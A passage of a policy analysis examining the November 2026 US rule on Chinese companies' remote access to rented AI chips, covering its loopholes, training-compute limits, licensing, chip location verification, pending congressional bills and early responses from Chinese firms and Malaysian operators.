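TSMC put several shipments to Chinese and non-Chinese designers on hold while it checked them against the new rule, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*. Nikkei's source said the rule affected chips for phones and cars as well as data centers, and would delay many developers, especially Asian start-ups. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) notes that TSMC has not confirmed the pause and that nobody has said how many shipments it affected. The presumption was almost two years old by then, but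 foundries could no longer clear as many ordinary chips by estimating their transistor counts.

An approved packager's confirmation of the count still overcomes the presumption for a designer in Japan, but no longer does for one in Malaysia. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports concern in South Korea that the change will hurt Samsung's foundry business and Korean packagers, which had used the approved-packager route to handle orders from designers in third countries quickly. The article says the change is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting advanced chips through shell companies in other countries.

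The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) had already repeated a familiar industry warning, that customers could turn to foreign suppliers, in response to the January 2025 rule. Switching is difficult for the most advanced chips because the foreign direct product rule covers nearly every foundry outside China that can make them. It is much easier for the Singaporean firm's car chip, because the firm's Shenzhen owner could move the order to SMIC, China's largest foundry, which can make chips at 14 nanometers and has produced 7-nanometer ones.

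TSMC would then lose a customer and SMIC would gain business, with no benefit to American security if the chip really was for cars. But SMIC has limited capacity at these nodes, and Huawei needs it for Ascend processors. Any wafer SMIC uses for car chips is one it cannot use for AI chips, so the change could slow Huawei a little, at least until SMIC builds more capacity.

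## What closing remote access would require

BIS can stop a foundry's chips or a server maker's racks at delivery, but a company that rents out computing power ships no hardware to its customers. To cut Chinese companies off completely from rented American chips, BIS would need legal authority over the rental itself. It would also need to identify the actual customers, track how much computing power each one uses across all its providers, verify what operators report, and impose penalties strong enough to deter foreign operators.

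The November 2026 rule partly meets each requirement. BIS relies on its authority over the chips, which is strong for new deliveries but weak for existing tenants. The rule counts computing power by data center, not by customer. Suppliers have to collect an operator's customer checks, but nobody regularly verifies them.

Mint reports that operators who keep large Chinese tenants without a license after February risk fines, criminal charges or being put on a trade blacklist. A fine is hard to collect from a Malaysian company with no American assets. Blacklisting is a stronger threat because it cuts off new chips and spare parts, but it matters less to an operator that already has all the chips it wants. Aolani has more to lose, since it wants American companies to make up at least 70 percent of its customers by mid-2027.

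### How much training fits under the limit

An operator can rent Chinese companies up to 757 H100s at one site without a license under section 744.24. Each chip performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second at full speed. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so suppose they average 40 percent of that. In 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, they would perform:

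757 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The 90-day run is about a ninth of that size, and the table compares it with other runs. The V3 figure applies the same 40 percent to the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported.

| Training run | Operations | Time on 757 H100s at 40 percent |
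|---|---|---|
| 90 days at the limit | 2.3 × 10^24 | 90 days |
| DeepSeek V3, final run | about 4 × 10^24 | 5 months |
| GPT-4, Epoch AI's estimate | about 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.2 years |
| AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for model weights | 10^26 | 10.6 years |

The estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. TPP is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes, so the same 757 chips can do twice as many operations if the developer uses 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, as DeepSeek largely did for V3.

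A limit per data center therefore caps how fast a company can train at one site, but not how much it trains in total, because BIS set no limit on rental length or the number of sites. No leading developer would spend two years on a GPT-4-sized run, so the limit keeps the largest models out of reach at a single site. It is much less effective against smaller models, or specialized ones that a laboratory can wait for.

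How much this matters depends on what BIS wants to prevent. Its stated concern is models that help to design weapons or run cyberattacks. A fixed limit gets weaker each year against those models, because developers learn to build equally capable ones with fewer operations. DeepSeek's V3, released 21 months after GPT-4, needed about a fifth of the operations and was at least as good. If BIS instead wants American developers to stay ahead, a fixed limit works better each year, because their clusters grow while a restricted competitor's don't.

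BIS could lower the limit, but at a tenth of the current level, about 75 H100s, operators would have to investigate many ordinary business customers. It could instead cap the chip-hours each customer rents per year across all operators. The 90-day run uses about 1.6 million chip-hours. A yearly cap would require every operator to report usage to someone who could add it up.

### Spreading the work over several providers

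A Chinese company could rent 757 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, for a total of 7,570, and no operator would need a license. Some work is easy to split this way, such as answering users' questions, testing variations of a model or generating training data.

A single large training run is much harder to divide among sites, because the chips have to exchange partial results and connections between cities are far slower than those inside a building. Researchers have found methods that exchange results less often. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used machines on three continents to train a model with 10 billion parameters, but DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion. If a customer used ten sites for one training run, the sites might count as "linked data centers", since they would share a workload over a digital connection. But the customer would have made the link, and the operators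 might not know about each other.

This gap is moderately serious. Chinese companies are thought to rent about a million H100-equivalents, and replacing them would take more than 1,300 separate sites. A hundred cooperative operators could supply only about 75,700 H100s, or 8 percent of the total. That would be far too few to replace the capacity in Johor, but more than enough for a weapons laboratory.

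Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track how much computing power they give each customer group across linked sites. This would catch a company that rents from one operator through five subsidiaries, but not one that rents from five operators, because competitors don't share customer lists.

### Data centers in the United States

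The export rules don't cover chips that stay in Virginia, as National Law Review points out, so the rules don't stop a Chinese company from renting 100,000 H100s there or its American subsidiary from buying them.

ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this point, but a clarification probably wouldn't be enough, because BIS's whole argument for regulating rentals abroad depends on someone having exported a chip. BIS would need different authority, such as the authority the Remote Access Security Act would provide.

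The United States has physical room for Chinese tenants, though American AI companies are competing for the same space. All the capacity that SemiAnalysis expected big Chinese internet companies to lease abroad by 2029 would fill only about 7 percent of the 56 gigawatts that ChinaTalk gives as the expected American capacity at the end of 2026.

This is the most serious gap in the text, because a company can use it without deceiving anyone. For now, informal pressure limits its use. The largest American cloud companies deal with the government constantly, and Oracle gave up its Tencent lease in Indonesia after officials only expressed concern. Smaller cloud companies have less to lose. According to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, Chinese AI companies are already exploring ways to use data centers in the United States and Europe through local entities without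 obvious ties to China. Industry insiders called these arrangements risky and said it would be hard to find clusters big enough to train new models.

Congress doesn't seem about to close remote access. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, names three chip bills that negotiators have agreed to attach to the annual defense bill, and the Remote Access Security Act is not among them. If that bill lapses in January, its supporters will have to start again in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The change of majority need not hurt the bill, which had almost no opponents in either party.

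### Intermediaries

BIS explicitly covered indirect access, including renting through a middleman, but such arrangements are hard to detect. Suppose a developer in Hangzhou has a friend in Singapore set up a company, which rents from a reseller, which rents from an operator in Spain. The operator asks the reseller about its customers and learns of a Singaporean company with a Singaporean owner. The reseller may believe this too. Without some other warning sign, the chip supplier that collects the operator's records can lawfully ship.

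Katten lists opaque resellers and brokers among the arrangements that can trigger the license requirement even in an allied country. It recommends that contracts ban resale, bar restricted companies from using the service, and let the operator audit customers and cut them off. These terms can deter a customer that fears losing its service, but a shell company can sign them without intending to comply.

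A large intermediary is easier to notice than a small one. ChinaTalk puts Megaspeed's reported purchases at $7.5 billion or more, well above the earlier figure of $4.6 billion, and says the company was at one point due to rent 68.4 megawatts from Bridge Data Centres in Malaysia, enough to power almost 50,000 H100s. Commerce noticed Megaspeed in 2024 but took two years to list it, so better information would not have been enough. For small intermediaries, the government may never get the information. Of the evasions BIS has already prohibited, this will probably supply the most computing power.

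### The recommender exemption

According to ChinaTalk, the former official Chris McGuire said the exemption for recommender systems could become "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through" if BIS interprets it broadly. ByteDance, probably the largest tenant in Johor, could run its video feed and its AI models on the same chips.

According to Katten, a supplier claiming the exemption must tell BIS who the customer is, how much total processing performance (TPP) it gets and what checks the supplier made. These disclosures don't show which programs ran on the chips. A US official told Mint that applicants must show that a data center does only commercial work that poses no security threat. That is hard to prove when the customer controls the cluster remotely.

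Katten also found an apparent conflict in the rule. The section exempts recommender systems, but under the preamble, operators serving them may continue for 90 days and then need a license. If BIS follows the preamble, the exemption will do little for existing data centers. Following the section without checking how the chips are used could exempt much of the computing power in Johor. BIS could avoid both problems by capping the exempt amount or requiring a record of what the chips ran.

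### Using finished models

A company can use an AI model without a cluster to train one. It can download published model weights, which the EAR doesn't control, or pay to use a closed model over the internet.

BIS's wording on "providing SI models to a D:5 company", which Holland & Knight quotes, may cover some of the paid use. It is unclear whether that includes a chatbot subscription, and in any case the rule doesn't apply to a developer that runs its model on servers in the United States.

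For most purposes this is a minor gap in the rules, since an accounting firm in Shanghai that uses an American chatbot doesn't gain the ability to build one. Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model to imitate a stronger model's answers, is more serious because it can save much of the computing power that the original developer used. ChinaTalk gives distillation and the theft of model weights as reasons why the gap between American and Chinese models is probably narrower than the gap in computing power. It adds that running even a copied model for millions of users takes a lot of chips, and the limit of 12 million TPP is low enough to affect that business too.

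Controls on data centers can do little about distillation. The developer of the original model would have to notice that a customer is systematically collecting the model's answers, perhaps through hundreds of accounts, and then cut that customer off.

### Licenses decided case by case

A single license could provide access to more computing power than hundreds of small evasions. ByteDance's planned cluster with Aolani is more than a hundred times the limit. According to ChinaTalk, BIS expects about a hundred more applications a year under the November rule. BIS has not said which factors it will consider for data centers.

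ChinaTalk modeled how many months later China would reach a given amount of computing power with the rule than without it. The model counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, including rented ones. Each 10 percentage points of rented computing power that the rule stops adds a little more than a month of delay for China's most advanced clusters by the end of 2028. The six-month delay in the newsletter's headline would therefore require stopping somewhat more than half of the rentals. About half of the uncertainty in the results comes from not knowing how much the rule will stop, which depends on evasion and on how many licenses BIS grants.

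Commerce may grant licenses generously. It will decide most of the cases, and McGuire told the Wall Street Journal that it had resisted the rule "to the bitter end", as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports. However, Mint found that Southeast Asian operators expect licenses to be hard to get.

The original text of Representative Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress stop some chip sales to China by passing a joint resolution within 30 days, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026). That power probably would not cover a license for a Malaysian data center with a Chinese tenant.

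BIS can also use licenses to impose requirements that the rule lacks. It could approve a tenant on condition that the operator reports monthly usage, allows audits and refuses large training runs, much as it attached conditions on remote users to the H200 sales in January.

### Identifying customers and reporting workloads

The technology for customer checks is mature, since banks have identified their customers for decades and cloud companies already collect names and payment details. The November rule requires suppliers to ask for the results of these checks. It doesn't require the operator to report directly to BIS, whereas Commerce's abandoned 2024 proposal would have required American cloud companies to do so.

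Ownership checks would burden every customer, since an operator can only find its few Chinese customers by checking them all. A small European start-up would have to disclose its investors to rent a server, and the operator might have to pass their names to an American supplier and then to BIS. Providers can fairly object that this gives an advantage to competitors that ask fewer questions. The stronger criticism is that the checks work best against companies that don't hide who owns them.

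Nvidia has tried a cruder method, telling data center operators in early November that 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. At a site with 10,000 H100s, that would still leave 4,900 for Chinese customers, more than six times BIS's limit. Nvidia can enforce its policy quickly by refusing to sell, but it loses revenue each time.

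Requiring operators to report large workloads would address the problem of customers who split their rentals among unrelated providers. Operators already measure chip-hours for billing. If each reported any customer that used more than, say, 500,000 chip-hours in a quarter, an agency could add up the totals and find a company that rents 757 chips from each of ten providers. Running 757 H100s for 90 days would use more than three times the threshold.

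It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. An operator can see electricity use and traffic between chips without reading the customer's data, and a large training run tends to produce a steady, synchronized load for weeks. But a customer could disguise this pattern by mixing in other work, and nobody has much experience with customers who try. A foreign government would also learn from the reports which companies are preparing large AI projects. A German carmaker might be more willing to share that information with its own government than with the US government.

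### Checking where the chips are

Lawmakers have made more progress on a different tool, location verification, which would show whether a chip is in the right country. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the most popular method. Each modern GPU can prove its identity with a secret key that only it has. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a signal, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures how long the exchange took.

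A signal travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber. If a landmark in Singapore gets a chip's reply after 2 milliseconds, the signal took at most 1 millisecond each way, so the chip is within 200 kilometers. A chip in Johor can pass that test easily. One in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply. A smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make a signal travel faster.

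Companies already use the underlying feature commercially, and engineers have demonstrated the location check on H100s. A full system would still need landmark servers near the main data center regions and a way to deal with chips that stop responding. Such a chip may be in China, in storage or broken, so someone would have to visit the site to find out. The smugglers who allegedly showed an American officer dummy servers would have found this test harder to fool, because a dummy has no key.

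Transformer reports that semiconductor companies seem to dislike the idea of location checks on chips. Nvidia has argued that remote controls built into chips would give hackers a target. That objection is stronger against a switch that can turn a chip off than against a check that only measures signal delay to estimate location. The check doesn't reveal what the customer is computing, and a data center's location to within a few hundred kilometers is not very sensitive. The larger commercial risk is that foreign buyers would distrust a chip that reports its location to the United States and prefer another supplier. Beijing already suspected back doors in the H20.

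The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location verification. The bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 did not specify a method. The White House endorsed exploring the technology that July. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the House version in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The bill would also require chip manufacturers to report credible information about diversion and Commerce to study further safeguards.

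On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, the Banking Committee chairman, gave the last approval needed to add the Chip Security Act to the final defense package. Eastland reports that the text had changed very little and that Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century. Congress had not yet passed this one when she reported this, but the act was likely to become law.

Location checks would not prevent remote access. ByteDance's rented racks in Johor would pass them because the racks are where they should be. The checks matter here mainly because an operator that loses its Chinese tenants may be tempted to sell them the hardware, and the checks would make that sale easier to detect.

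### Help from insiders and allies

Data center employees often know who the real customer is. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay people who report violations to BIS between 10 and 30 percent of the fines collected, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. On a fine the size of Applied Materials' $252 million penalty, they would receive $25 million to $76 million. BIS would have to investigate credible reports within 60 days, and employers could not punish employees who made them. Paying for reports needs no new technology, and it could work for rentals as well as smuggling if the courts accept that an unlicensed rental is a violation. It also depends on BIS collecting the fine, which is harder with foreign companies.

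Allied governments could help most with enforcement abroad. If Spain required its data centers to get permission before renting large clusters to Chinese companies, Spanish inspectors could enter the building and Spanish courts could collect the penalty, whatever American law allows. Malaysia's plan to make data centers disclose GPU imports and power use is the nearest example so far. Those disclosures could reveal missing chips, but they wouldn't show who is renting a cluster, so the government would also have to ask about tenants.

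Allies have reasons to hesitate, because their operators would lose customers while American data centers could still serve the same Chinese companies under the current rules. A government that has to justify this to its own industry would probably want Washington to restrict American data centers first. BIS's threat of import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion may speed up compliance, but it isn't likely to lead to thorough inspections.

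### How Chinese companies are adjusting

The evidence covers only the first weeks, and existing operators have until February to get licenses. The clearest signs come from companies that serve Chinese customers. Bankers are reconsidering plans to finance Aolani's purchase of Nvidia chips for ByteDance, according to Hindustan Times. Aolani had already signed FriendliAI, a San Francisco AI company, as a customer in September.

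Mint reports that the Malaysian arm of Damac, a data center operator based in Dubai, gave up its deposit and cancelled a $49 million land deal one day after the rule took effect. It had announced the deal four days earlier. A person familiar with the matter said that Damac provides Alibaba with infrastructure for Nvidia computing. Damac did not comment, so its reason is inferred from the timing. Operators may also have to cut prices to attract other customers, which would make capacity in Johor cheaper for American AI companies.

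The Chinese developer DeepSeek is training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal. Since mid-November it has also limited the length of documents its chatbot will read, to save chips for training. Chip shortages predate the new rule. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, suspended new subscriptions in July after releasing its Kimi K3 model, and in October it apologized for usage limits. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba said a lack of computing capacity had repeatedly slowed their work over the past year. The rule makes the shortage worse, but nobody can yet say by how much.

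### Whether tighter rules speed up China's own chips

Jensen Huang and other critics of the controls argue that China should stay dependent on American chips, and this argument applies to rentals as well as sales. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, thinks tighter access could lead Chinese technology companies to take chip development more seriously, though she expects it to "take a while". Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a congressional commission on China, answers that Beijing has already decided not to depend on foreign chips and will steal or build the technology whatever Washington allows.

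Supply is the main problem for the critics' argument in the short run. Huawei plans to make about 750,000 of its latest AI chip in 2026, far fewer than customers want. Even if each one matched an H100, a year's production would not replace the million H100-equivalents that China rents. To make more, Huawei needs better manufacturing equipment, which the United States and its allies restrict separately, so extra demand from ByteDance won't quickly produce extra chips.

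The critics have a better case on software. Moving from Nvidia's tools to Ascend takes months of engineering, which few companies would choose to do while they could still rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia. Once they have done that work, Huawei's chips are more useful to everyone in China, and the companies have less reason to return to Nvidia if the rules change again. If DeepSeek succeeds in training V5 mainly on Ascend, it will show that a leading model can be trained that way. But DeepSeek began this work before the November rule, so the rule can at most lead others to follow.

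How soon Huawei could supply them depends largely on chipmaking machines from companies such as the Dutch firm ASML, which expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. The Match Act, another of the bills bound for the defense package, would restrict sales of that equipment.
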